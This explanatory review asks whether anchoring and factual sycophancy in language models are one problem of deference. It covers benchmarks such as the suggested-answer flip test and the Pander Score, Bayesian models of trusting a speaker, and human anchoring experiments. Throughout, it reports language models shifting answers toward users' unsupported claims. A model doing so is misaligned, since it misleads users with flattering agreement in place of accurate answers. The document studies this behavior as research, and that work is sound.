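# Anchoring and sycophancy in language models: one problem of deference to what users say, or two?

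## What anchoring and sycophancy are, and how each is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number encountered earlier. People who have just heard a high number tend to guess higher than people who have just heard a low one. In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with or please its user more than the facts justify. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Psychologists have studied anchoring in people since the 1970s. Researchers began studying sycophancy in language models in the 2020s, and have since found that the models are also prone to anchoring.

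Anchoring and sycophancy have separate literatures, but a single prompt can produce both. Suppose a researcher asks a model "How many days does a lion's pregnancy last?", to which the right answer is about 110. The model answers 110 when asked plainly, 115 when the question follows "A slot machine stopped on 160", and 130 when it follows "I think it is 160". The rise to 115 is anchoring, because the slot machine has nothing to do with lions. The rise to 130 could be called either anchoring or sycophancy, because 160 is both a number in the prompt and the user's opinion. One possible explanation for both rises is that the model has learned to treat whatever a speaker mentions as evidence about the truth, even a slot machine's result. Another is that the model drifts toward any nearby number and has, separately, a trained habit of agreeing with the user, and the third prompt triggers both.

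### The two effects

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 *Science* article by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

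Tversky and Kahneman define anchoring more broadly than this experiment suggests. They use the term whenever different starting points lead to different estimates, each biased toward its starting point, and the starting point can be the person's own. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median guess was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the numbers in ascending order. The answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from there. Nobody had suggested a figure to them, so at least some anchoring in people does not depend on trusting a speaker.

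In research on language models, "anchor" usually has a narrower meaning. It is a number in the prompt toward which a later estimate moves, whether or not the number is relevant. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, use two kinds of test. In one, the model must say whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500 before it estimates the number. In the other, a remark that a slot machine stopped on 114 precedes a question about the weight of a pelican. The model could take 2,500 as a hint from the questioner, but 114 has no apparent connection to a pelican's weight. The effect also appears in the probabilities that models assign to candidate answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how anchors shift these probabilities in six open-source models and found mostly positive shifts, which varied widely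 in size from model to model.

A model shows factual sycophancy when it moves toward a user's unsupported false claim on a question it would otherwise answer correctly. The standard way to detect this is the suggested-answer test. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) give a model two versions of each multiple-choice question. The neutral version has only the question and its options. The other adds a cue, meaning text that points to one answer without valid evidence, such as "I believe the answer is B", where B is wrong. The cue can appear in the opening prompt or in a challenge after the model has answered. Shapira et al. keep only the questions that the model gets right in the neutral version, so that ignorance cannot explain a wrong answer. For the cue, they use the wrong option that is most plausible according to another model, which makes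 the test harder than one with a random wrong option.

The term "sycophancy" also covers other behaviors. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and separates behavior that concerns the user's positions from behavior that concerns the user as a person. The first kind includes giving in to a factual error, and the second includes flattering the user's intelligence or work and validating their feelings. Of the 106 experts surveyed for the paper, 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviors count. A model's ranking can depend on which behavior a benchmark measures. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of how readily models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of social validation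 in personal advice.

Only factual sycophancy could plausibly share an origin with anchoring. When a model praises a bad poem or reassures a user who has treated a friend badly, there is no number or answer for its estimate to move toward. Sycophancy itself may not be a single phenomenon, since Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback or with validating a user's moral views.

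### Measures

Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the oldest measure, the anchoring index, in 1995. They had one group estimate a set of quantities without anchors, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other people. The index is the difference between the median estimates after the high and low anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the medians differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

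Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a variant that first takes logarithms of the estimates and anchors, so that doubling a small quantity counts as much as doubling a large one. When there is only one anchor, researchers can use the estimate of an unanchored control group as a baseline. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* explains this variant, which divides the distance from the control estimate to the anchored estimate by the distance from the control estimate to the anchor.

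That last formula is nearly the same as the weight of advice, a measure from experiments where people make an estimate, hear someone else's, and revise their own. The weight of advice is the distance the estimate moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. In the lion example, the model moved 20 of the 50 days toward the user's figure of 160, a weight of 0.4. After the slot machine, it moved 5 of the 50 days, a weight of 0.1. The value is negative if the person moves away from the advice and undefined if the advice equals the first estimate. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people move about 30 percent of the way on average, although about 50 percent would generally be rational for well-meant advice that is independent of their own estimate.

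The average weight of 0.3 that people give advice isn't directly comparable to the human anchoring index of 0.4 to 0.6, because people in advice experiments commit to an estimate before they see the advice, while in most anchoring experiments they see the anchor first. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the anchor less weight than the advice, though they still moved toward it.

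*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that a mean weight of advice need not show that people consistently average the advice with their own estimates, since they may mix strategies. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move 30 percent of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopt it outright and seven who ignore it.

Opinions about whether a claim is true need a different scale, and some researchers use log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 90 percent has log-odds of about 2.2. The same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 100 percent. Going from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.2, while going from 95 to 99 percent adds about 1.65,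 which reflects how much more evidence the second change takes.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, built a measure of sycophancy on this scale. For each of 349 claims about the world they had language models write 32 prompts whose wording ranges from skeptical to convinced. Other language models then judged how strongly each prompt, and each reply, supports the claim, by asking what price would be fair for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The researchers threw out prompts that contained new evidence. For each claim they fitted a line,

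log-odds of the reply = a + b × log-odds of the prompt,

where a is the support that the model expresses when the user sounds neutral, and b is the slope. The Pander Score is the average slope times 100. A score of 20 means that the model moves about a fifth as far as the user. If it puts a claim at 30 percent for a neutral user, it will put it at about 40 percent for a user who sounds 90 percent sure.

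In August 2026, the developers' flagship models scored from essentially 0, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 28, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Scores were higher when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, ranging from 17 to 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Two models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's, but the order of the models hardly changed.

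The anchoring index, the weight of advice and the Pander Score are all slopes. Each divides a change in the output by a change in what the speaker said, or by the gap between what the speaker said and what the listener would have answered anyway. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) estimates the weight of advice as a regression coefficient and notes that the same method can serve for anchoring. On a Bayesian reading, such a slope reflects how reliable the listener takes the speaker to be. Two slopes are comparable only if they share a scale, so an anchoring index of 0.28 in days or kilometers and a Pander Score of 28 do not describe equal deference.

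The flip rate, the most common measure of factual sycophancy, is the share of initially correct answers that change to the cued wrong answer. If a model gets 200 questions right and the cue turns 50 of those answers into the suggested wrong one, the flip rate is 25 percent. Usage varies even within one paper. Shapira and colleagues count only changes to the suggested answer when they compare speakers, but any changed answer when they alter the network. Because the flip rate is a proportion rather than a slope, it records whether an answer changed, not how far the model's probabilities moved. On a question with two options, a model that falls from 95 to 60 percent on the right answer has moved 2.5 units of log-odds without flipping, while one that falls from 52 to 48 percent has flipped after moving only 0.16 units. A low flip rate may therefore reflect the model's initial confidence rather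 than a small effect of the user's opinion.

One experiment on people used both kinds of measure. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathologists estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's prediction in view. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first assessments at a rate of about 7 percent, but in a regression on the same data, the AI's number had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the pathologist's own first estimate.

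*Assimilation to External Cues* found, in existing data on people, that experiments measure individuals' advice taking reliably but their anchoring mostly unreliably. A weak correlation between the two scores would be poor evidence that they reflect separate traits, because noise in the anchoring scores would weaken the correlation even if both reflected the same trait.

### What "one problem" could mean

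Someone who calls anchoring and sycophancy one problem may mean that they rest on the same inference, that the same parts of the network produce them, or that one remedy would work on both. Each claim needs its own evidence.

If anchoring and sycophancy come from the same inference, a model treats the slot machine's 160 and the user's 160 as evidence of different strength, and how far it moves depends on how accurate it takes each source to be. A higher stated reliability should then produce a steeper slope, for both numbers and claims, and who the source is should matter little once its reliability is fixed. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) designed a comparison of this sort in *BASIL*, where a model gives a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, or with the user's. They accept that a user's opinion is evidence, and count as sycophancy only the extra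 movement that the user causes, though how much movement is too much remains in dispute. An openly random number is the hardest case for a shared inference, because it has no reliability and a listener who reasoned well would not move at all.

The main rival explanation is that sycophancy comes from training on human ratings, which rewards agreement because people tend to rate replies that agree with them more highly. A base model has been through only pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after that: fine-tuning on examples of good assistant replies, optimization toward replies that people prefer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Base models should show anchoring but not sycophancy if approval is the whole cause of sycophancy, and they should already show both if both effects come from an inference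 learned from text.

If anchoring and sycophancy share machinery, they depend on some of the same components of the network. A language model processes a prompt through many layers, most of which contain attention heads. An attention head is a small unit that carries information from earlier words to the point where the model is producing its next word, for example from "160" to the place where the answer goes. To establish that the two effects share such components, researchers have to find the ones that matter for sycophancy, disable them, and see whether anchoring weakens too, or do the same in the other direction. Similar activity during both tasks would not be enough, since activity can accompany a behavior without causing it. The test also needs control tasks, because damage to the model's general ability to read its prompt would weaken both effects. Even a positive result would not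 settle whether the two effects are one problem of deference, because the shared components might simply copy whatever the prompt mentions, regardless of its reliability.

The direct test for a shared remedy is to train a model against only one effect and then measure the other. The measurement has to include cases in which the user or the source is right, because a model that ignored everything it was told would score 0 on every measure above, but nobody could correct its mistakes. The aim is selectivity, meaning that the model follows correct or well-supported claims and resists the rest. Neither success nor failure would settle whether the two effects have a common cause. Training might succeed by teaching the model to work through the question before answering, a habit that could help with two unrelated faults. It might fail because a model trained on thousands of questions that include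 "I think the answer is B" may learn only to disregard that sentence.

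## How a Bayesian listener would treat a speaker's number and a speaker's opinion

A Bayesian listener treats what a speaker says as evidence and uses Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs. The rule multiplies the prior, which is how probable each possibility seemed beforehand, by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true. The resulting shift in belief looks like anchoring when the speaker mentions a number and like factual sycophancy when the speaker states an opinion. In both cases, the size of the shift depends on attributed reliability, meaning how accurate the listener thinks the speaker is.

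### A speaker's number

Suppose a listener thinks that a lion's pregnancy lasts about 100 days but is unsure. Her uncertainty follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 20 days, so she gives the range from 80 to 120 about a two-thirds chance. A speaker then says "160". She assumes that the speaker's errors also follow a normal distribution, centered on the truth, with a standard deviation of 40 days. For each possible length t, Bayes' rule multiplies two curves:

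exp(−(t − 100)² / (2 × 20²)) × exp(−(160 − t)² / (2 × 40²)).

The first is her prior, and the second is the likelihood of hearing "160" if the truth is t. Their product is another bell curve, and its peak is her new estimate. Setting the derivative of the combined exponent to zero gives

new estimate = prior mean + w × (stated number − prior mean),

w = prior variance / (prior variance + speaker variance),

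where a variance is the square of a standard deviation. Here w is 400 / (400 + 1,600), or 0.2, and the estimate rises to 112. If the listener knew less about lions and her own standard deviation were 40, w would be 0.5 and the estimate would rise to 130.

This w is the weight of advice. It equals 0.5 when the listener thinks the speaker is as accurate as she is. In experiments on people it averages 0.3, the weight she would give if she thought the speaker's typical error was about one and a half times her own.

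### A speaker's opinion

Odds make the update on an opinion easier to calculate. Suppose a listener believes with probability 0.8 that the answer is A rather than B, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a speaker who is right 60 percent of the time says B. The speaker would say B 40 percent of the time if the answer were A and 60 percent of the time if it were B, so the odds on A fall to 4 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 2.7 to 1, and the listener's belief in A falls to 0.73. If the speaker were right 90 percent of the time, the odds would fall to 4 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.44 to 1, and the listener's belief in A would fall to 0.31.

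In the second case she answers B. With two options, a Bayesian listener changes her answer exactly when the speaker's accuracy exceeds her own confidence, so a change to a wrong answer doesn't prove that she reasoned badly. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a bare assertion is sometimes true. In their account, a factually sycophantic model gives the user's claim too much weight, treating an unsupported "I think it's B" as though it came from a much better source.

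In both calculations, the speaker's influence depends on how reliable the listener thinks the speaker is. Reliability enters as the speaker's variance for a number and as the speaker's accuracy r for an opinion, which shifts the log-odds by ln(r / (1 − r)), or 0.4 at 60 percent accuracy and 2.2 at 90 percent. A random device has no effect in either case. Its number is unrelated to the truth, which is equivalent to infinite speaker variance and gives a w of 0. A coin that picks between A and B is right half the time, so it multiplies the odds by 1. With ten options, chance is 10 percent, so a source that is right half the time would be substantial evidence.

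A listener who is less certain of her own estimate gives more weight to a speaker's number. A speaker's opinion shifts her log-odds by the same amount whatever she believed before, but the shift in probability depends on her prior belief. Disagreement from the speaker who is right 60 percent of the time lowers a belief of 0.5 to 0.4, but a belief of 0.95 only to 0.93. Flip rates should therefore be higher for listeners who are less sure.

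### Doubt about whether the speaker knows

The calculations so far assume that the speaker knows something about the question. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) analyzes a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann that drops this assumption. In that model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose answers are unrelated to the truth, and the listener does not know which. Merdes and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat an unreliable source as a randomizer when the listener does not know how it arrives at its answers, though few real sources answer at random.

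The same doubt can be added to the lion example. Say there is a 0.3 chance that the speaker is informed, with a standard deviation of 40 as before, and that an uninformed speaker names any number from 0 to 400 with equal probability. An uninformed speaker then has a probability density of 1/400, or 0.0025, at 160. For an informed speaker, the listener adds her own variance to the speaker's, which gives a normal distribution around 100 with a variance of 2,000 and a density of about 0.0036 at 160. After hearing "160", she puts the chance that the speaker is informed at

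(0.3 × 0.0036) / (0.3 × 0.0036 + 0.7 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.38.

She would move 12 days for an informed speaker and not at all for an uninformed one, so she moves 0.38 × 12 days, to about 104.6. Other numbers give these results:

| Stated number | Chance that the speaker is informed, after hearing it | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.58 | 102.3 |
| 160 | 0.38 | 104.6 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 102.2 |
| 300 | below 0.001 | 100.0 |

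The shift is largest when the stated number is about 160. Higher numbers are increasingly strong evidence that the speaker doesn't know.

When a speaker gives an implausible opinion, he loses influence on later questions but not on the current one. Suppose he has a 0.3 chance of being reliable and otherwise tosses a coin, so that he is right 65 percent of the time. If he says B to the listener who believed A with probability 0.8, her belief in A falls to 0.68, and the chance she gives to his being reliable falls from 0.3 to 0.15. Her log-odds shift toward B by 0.62 however unlikely B seemed to her.

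Wilson, Arora and colleagues, in *A Rational Account of Anchor Effects in Hindsight Bias*, apply almost the same model to people's memories of their own estimates. They use data from an experiment by Hardt and Pohl, in which participants answered questions such as how old Gandhi was when he died. A week later, participants saw what they believed were other people's answers, then tried to recall their own. Their recollections shifted toward the other answers, and the shift grew with distance up to a point and then shrank. The model reproduces that rise and fall, but not the larger shift that low anchors caused, and Wilson and colleagues did not fit it to individual participants. Earlier experiments on implausible anchors had conflicting results. Strack and Mussweiler found that implausible anchors were as effective as plausible ones, while Chapman and Johnson found no significant effect of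 extreme anchors.

Research on advice is consistent with the model. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes experiments in which people gave distant advice less weight, including one in which they seemed to ignore the most distant opinions and average the rest. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is*, show that this pattern follows from rational inference when someone knows her own competence better than the adviser's. But a falling weight is weaker evidence for the model than a falling shift, because the estimate can still move further as the weight falls. In the table, this happens between 120 and 160, where the weight drops from 0.12 to 0.08.

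### Why a listener would trust by default

When a speaker merely mentions a number, the listener needs some reason to think it bears on the question. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed one in 1975. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by following four maxims: to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to say as much as the listener needs and no more, to be relevant, and to be clear. If a cooperative speaker mentions 160 days just before asking about lions, the number probably has something to do with lions. Merdes and colleagues add that what people say must be true more often than not, since otherwise communication would not be worth the trouble.

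In *Judgement in a social context* (1993), Schwarz argues that this expectation partly explains many well-known errors of judgment. In one experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave people a description of a man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. People relied on the description and neglected how many engineers were in the group he came from. Schwarz and three colleagues repeated the experiment with a group that was 30 percent engineers. When they told participants that a psychologist had written the description, the average estimate was 76 percent. When they said that a computer had assembled the same sentences at random from psychologists' material, the average fell to 40 percent. Participants had apparently assumed that a psychologist would not give them a useless description.

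A survey experiment comes closer to anchoring because both the cue and the answer are numerical. Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. When the answer options ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours", 37.5 percent reported more than two and a half hours. When the options ran from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours", 16.2 percent did. Respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale represented typical behavior. Schwarz also describes unpublished data in which the effect disappeared when researchers told people that the survey was testing whether the options were suitable. It also disappeared when they told students that the scale came from a survey of the elderly.

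People also read more into a number's precision when a person chose the number, as Zhang and Schwarz (2013) found in *The power of precise numbers*. They told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, estimates were on average $8.20 below a price of $30 but only $4.70 below a price of $29.75. When a computer had supposedly averaged prices from several stores, the gaps were $7.60 and $8.10, which did not differ significantly.

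This account covers only part of anchoring. Zhang and Schwarz note that an anchor has more influence when the experimenter asks whether the answer is higher or lower than it, which makes the number look relevant, but that smaller effects occur without that question. Anchoring researchers also try to keep participants from inferring that the number is relevant. In the procedure described in the chapter *Anchoring effect*, for example, participants read that a device like a wheel of fortune chose the numbers. *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, 2004) makes the more limited claim that experiments which break the norms of conversation overstate how common judgment errors are in ordinary life.

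A language model could learn the same default from text, because most of its training text comes from people who were trying to communicate. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that cooperative habits show up in the statistics of text. In their simplest case, where speakers pick true sentences at random, "John has two cats" implies "John has a cat" exactly when a speaker who has said the first sentence is as likely to add the second as to repeat the first. They prove a similar result for speakers who balance being informative against being brief. A program that knew these probabilities perfectly could work out which sentences imply which. However, the theorems concern meaning rather than trust, and real models are far from perfect. Merrill and colleagues estimate that for ten-word sentences, getting the probabilities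 from raw counts would require about ten million times the text used to train GPT-3.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained a model on statements that give famous people made-up aliases, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, while statements with the second contradicted them. They then trained the model on new statements that carried the same tags but had no accompanying questions. The model absorbed more from the statements with the tag that had been reliable, although nothing in training had labeled either tag as trustworthy.

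The difference was small, and it concerns what a model stores during training rather than how it treats its prompt. On a more direct test of the aliases, statements with a new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why. The model also absorbed some of the statements with the unreliable tag, though they were misleading, probably because the alias and the name appeared side by side. That looks more like anchoring by proximity than an inference about a source.

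Reliability also depends on motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with a rational listener who assumes that speakers choose their words to maximize

λ × the listener's gain + (1 − λ) × the speaker's gain,

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. In simple scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine, a speaker recommended a product, and the researchers varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker stood to earn. The judgments of models without extended reasoning correlated with the rational listener's at above 0.78, while reasoning models ranged from 0.32 to 0.72. On 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos the correlation was below 0.2, though it rose substantially when the prompt drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives.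 These models could evidently discount a speaker with something to sell, but often failed to do so when the prompt contained many other details.

Other researchers also link models' errors to their conversational skill. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, offer a conversational explanation for why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?*, treat bias from context as a side effect of models' ability to grasp a speaker's intent.

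### Predictions, and which of them rival theories share

The Bayesian account makes five testable predictions about language models. The table compares them with the predictions of two rival accounts, one in which models agree with users to win their approval and another in which models copy whatever the prompt mentions.

| Change to the prompt | Bayesian listener | Approval-seeking | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
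| The source has a higher stated accuracy | Larger effect | No change | No change |
| The listener is less sure of the answer | Larger effect | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| The number comes from a random device | No effect | No effect | Effect remains |
| The stated number is implausible | Smaller effect, beyond some distance | No clear prediction | No change |
| The user will not see the answer | No change | Smaller effect | No change |

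The second prediction cannot separate the theories, because almost any influence is stronger on a listener who is unsure. It also follows from insufficient adjustment, an older theory that people start at the anchor, move toward more plausible values and stop too early. They stop sooner when the range of plausible values is wider. Under this theory, the effect of implausible numbers should level off as they become more extreme, rather than shrink as in the Bayesian account, because adjustment from any distant anchor stops at the same edge of the plausible range. However, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four studies with 898 people and could not confirm the theory's prediction that less time to adjust leaves estimates closer to the anchor. Other psychologists attribute anchoring to limited computation, with people stopping their thinking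 before they reach the Bayesian answer.

Stated accuracy is a better test, but an approval-seeking model could pass it too. A user who introduces a source as 90 percent accurate presumably trusts it, so a model that follows the source may be agreeing with the user. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their comparison, where mentioning only one outside opinion may suggest that the user leans toward it.

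Random numbers test the copying theory most directly. Jhang presents identical numbers to models either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a "reliable reference source". Any effect of the random number is evidence against an ideal Bayesian listener. A defender could reply that the listener has learned to trust whatever people mention and doesn't switch that trust off completely, but the formulas limit how much this can explain. If the listener in the lion example gives a supposedly random 160 a 5 percent chance of being informative, her estimate rises only to 100.9, or to about 103 with a prior standard deviation of 80. The weight on a number can never exceed the probability that it is informative. To match the index of 0.36 from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, a Bayesian listener would have to give at least one of the wheel's numbers more than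 a one-in-three chance of being informative.

The prediction about who sees the answer tests for approval-seeking. Shapira and colleagues tell the model either that the user will see its answer and may respond, or that only an independent grader will see it. If the model agrees just to please the user, it should agree less in the second case. Equal agreement in both cases would be evidence against the model calculating how to win approval, but it could still have learned during post-training to agree out of habit. Distinguishing such a habit from an inference learned from text requires a comparison with base models.

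## People who are told a number is useless and follow it anyway

People find it difficult to give no weight to a number they know has nothing to do with the question, as a Bayesian listener would. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants made an estimate, saw a piece of advice that was introduced as useless, and then gave a final estimate. Participants still moved toward the advice.

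*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) lists what appear to be the same four experiments. In each, 28 to 99 German students estimated distances and could earn a reward for accuracy. Their average weight of advice was between 0.21 and 0.24. Those averages pool all the conditions, so the weight students gave to the useless advice alone may have been lower.

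Schultze and colleagues call the movement anchoring rather than trust because it remained after they controlled for intentional use of the advice. They also found that the part they attribute to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice. If that part were leftover trust, better advice should have increased it. On this view, the weight given to a speaker's number is the sum of two parts. One rises with how reliable the speaker is thought to be, and the other, which the Bayesian formula lacks, is constant.

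Participants may not have believed that the advice was useless. In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), Schultze (2010) told people that a computer had generated the numbers at random and that the numbers had no validity at all. People still failed to discount them completely. He explains this partly by people misjudging the validity of the advice, which amounts to misplaced trust, and partly by how they search their memories.

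People in psychology experiments have some reason to doubt that a number is useless when they are told it is. Tversky and Kahneman rigged their wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, and Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, notes that deception is common in experiments on how people use AI. But a Bayesian participant who gave supposedly random advice a weight of 0.2 would have to believe there was at least a one-in-five chance that it was informative. Controlling for intentional use accounts for this possibility only if the measure of intention detects such partial belief.

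Politeness is another possible motive. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) cites a suggestion by Harvey and Fischer that people take at least a little advice because an advisor they ignored might stop helping. That would resemble sycophancy. It is a poor explanation for the influence of Schultze's random numbers, since the computer that generates them can't be offended, though a participant might still want to please the experimenter.

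### Thinking that stops early

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman explain anchoring without appealing to trust. In their resource-rational model, people make the best use of limited time and mental effort. A person who cannot calculate the best estimate samples possible values instead. She starts at the anchor, considers a nearby value, and compares how plausible the two are given what she knows. If the new value is more plausible, she moves to it. If it is less plausible, she moves with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the current value, and otherwise stays. Then she repeats the process. After enough steps, she visits each value roughly in proportion to its probability, and the starting point no longer matters.

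She stops before then, with some bias remaining, because each step takes effort and improves her estimate less than the one before. Suppose her knowledge of lions points to 100 days, she starts at 160, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining error on average. The first step brings her 12 days closer, the seventh about 3.1 and the eighth about 2.5. If she would rather be off by 3 more days than take another step, she should stop after the seventh, at about 113 days. If she would accept only 1 more day of error to avoid a step, she should take twelve steps and stop at about 104.

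The Bayesian listener who heard "160" from a moderately reliable speaker moved from 100 days to 112. Someone who follows the number after being told it is useless reaches almost the same estimate without any view about the speaker, so we can't tell from the size of one shift which process produced it.

In this model, a random anchor should leave just as much bias as an informative one if the person starts from it. That condition is hard to meet in the useless-advice experiments, because participants already had their own estimates. If they started from those and adjusted too little, they would stay too close to them. Treffenstädt notes that researchers once used this idea to explain why people generally underuse advice, but that comparisons have favored other explanations. The model could account for the effect of useless advice only if people abandoned their own starting point for a number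 they had just heard was worthless.

The model also predicts less bias when people have more time. Collins describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers saw an AI system's prediction of whether a student would pass a class and had 10 to 25 seconds to make their own. Workers with 25 seconds disagreed with the system's wrong predictions more often, though Collins considers the result barely significant. Adjustment is also not the only possible explanation. Workers may have deferred to the system unless they saw a clear reason not to, which would have been reasonable because the researchers had told them it was 85 percent accurate.

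Rewarding people for accuracy often fails to reduce anchoring, which led some researchers to conclude that people do not deliberately adjust from anchors that others give them. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* challenges that conclusion by showing that people are typically unsure which way to adjust. Someone who doesn't know whether the answer lies above or below the anchor may think harder and move back toward it, so the failure of rewards is weak evidence against adjustment.

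### Facts that match the number

Strack and Mussweiler's theory of selective accessibility explains anchoring through memory. When people compare a quantity with an anchor, they test whether the anchor could be the answer, mainly by looking for facts that fit. Someone who considers whether a lion's pregnancy lasts 160 days may think of how large lions are and how long elephants carry their young. With an anchor of 60 days, she may think instead that a lion is a cat, and that house cats give birth after about two months. The facts she has just recalled come to mind most easily when she makes her own estimate, so the estimate moves toward the anchor. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) offers a similar account, in which anchors make some features of the thing being judged more available than others.

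Under this theory, a random number should influence people's estimates as long as they seriously consider it as an answer, because the facts they recall are all true and only the selection is skewed. The theory also explains the effect of useless advice more easily than the sampling model does, since people can recall new facts after making a first estimate. Schultze uses it to explain the part of his results that misjudged validity does not. People influenced in this way may not notice, because they can reject the number and still rely on the facts it led them to recall.

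The theory implies that a number nobody considers as an answer should have little effect. Researchers can test this with incidental anchors, which are numbers that merely appear in the setting, such as one in a product's name. Critcher and Gilovich reported an effect in one such experiment, but a replication with a much larger sample found none, according to a comment in *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If that result is typical, not every number people see influences their answers.

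Experts are also influenced by numbers that nobody offered as an estimate. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges read about a serious injury and decided how much compensation to award. One group awarded $1,249,000 on average. Another group first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that it fell short of the court's $75,000 minimum, and these judges awarded $882,000 on average. Their average was about 31 percent closer to the $75,000 figure, which is only a legal threshold. Some trust may still have been involved, because a judge could reasonably infer that a case is not worth millions if anyone disputes that it meets the minimum.

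Other researchers place the failure earlier, when people decide whether to take in a number at all. *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice* (Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues, 2019) studies people who give misleading advice too much weight. "Metacognitive myopia" means that people respond closely to the information in front of them but are poor at checking whether it is valid. In *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm combining advice taking and implicit directed forgetting*, Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter asked 159 people to estimate the cost of building a house from valid and invalid price quotations. Participants tried to process the invalid quotations and correct for them later instead of ignoring them. An incomplete correction would leave the estimate pulled toward a number the person knows to be wrong.

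*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes anchoring partly to people avoiding adjustments that seem extreme, which requires neither trust nor memory. Its experiments varied whether participants thought about a small or a large distance from the anchor. A given adjustment should seem more modest next to a large distance, so people should be willing to adjust further. The last digit of each participant's phone number determined the condition. Participants could hardly suspect the researchers of choosing that digit for a reason, so it is a cleaner source of randomness than a rigged wheel.

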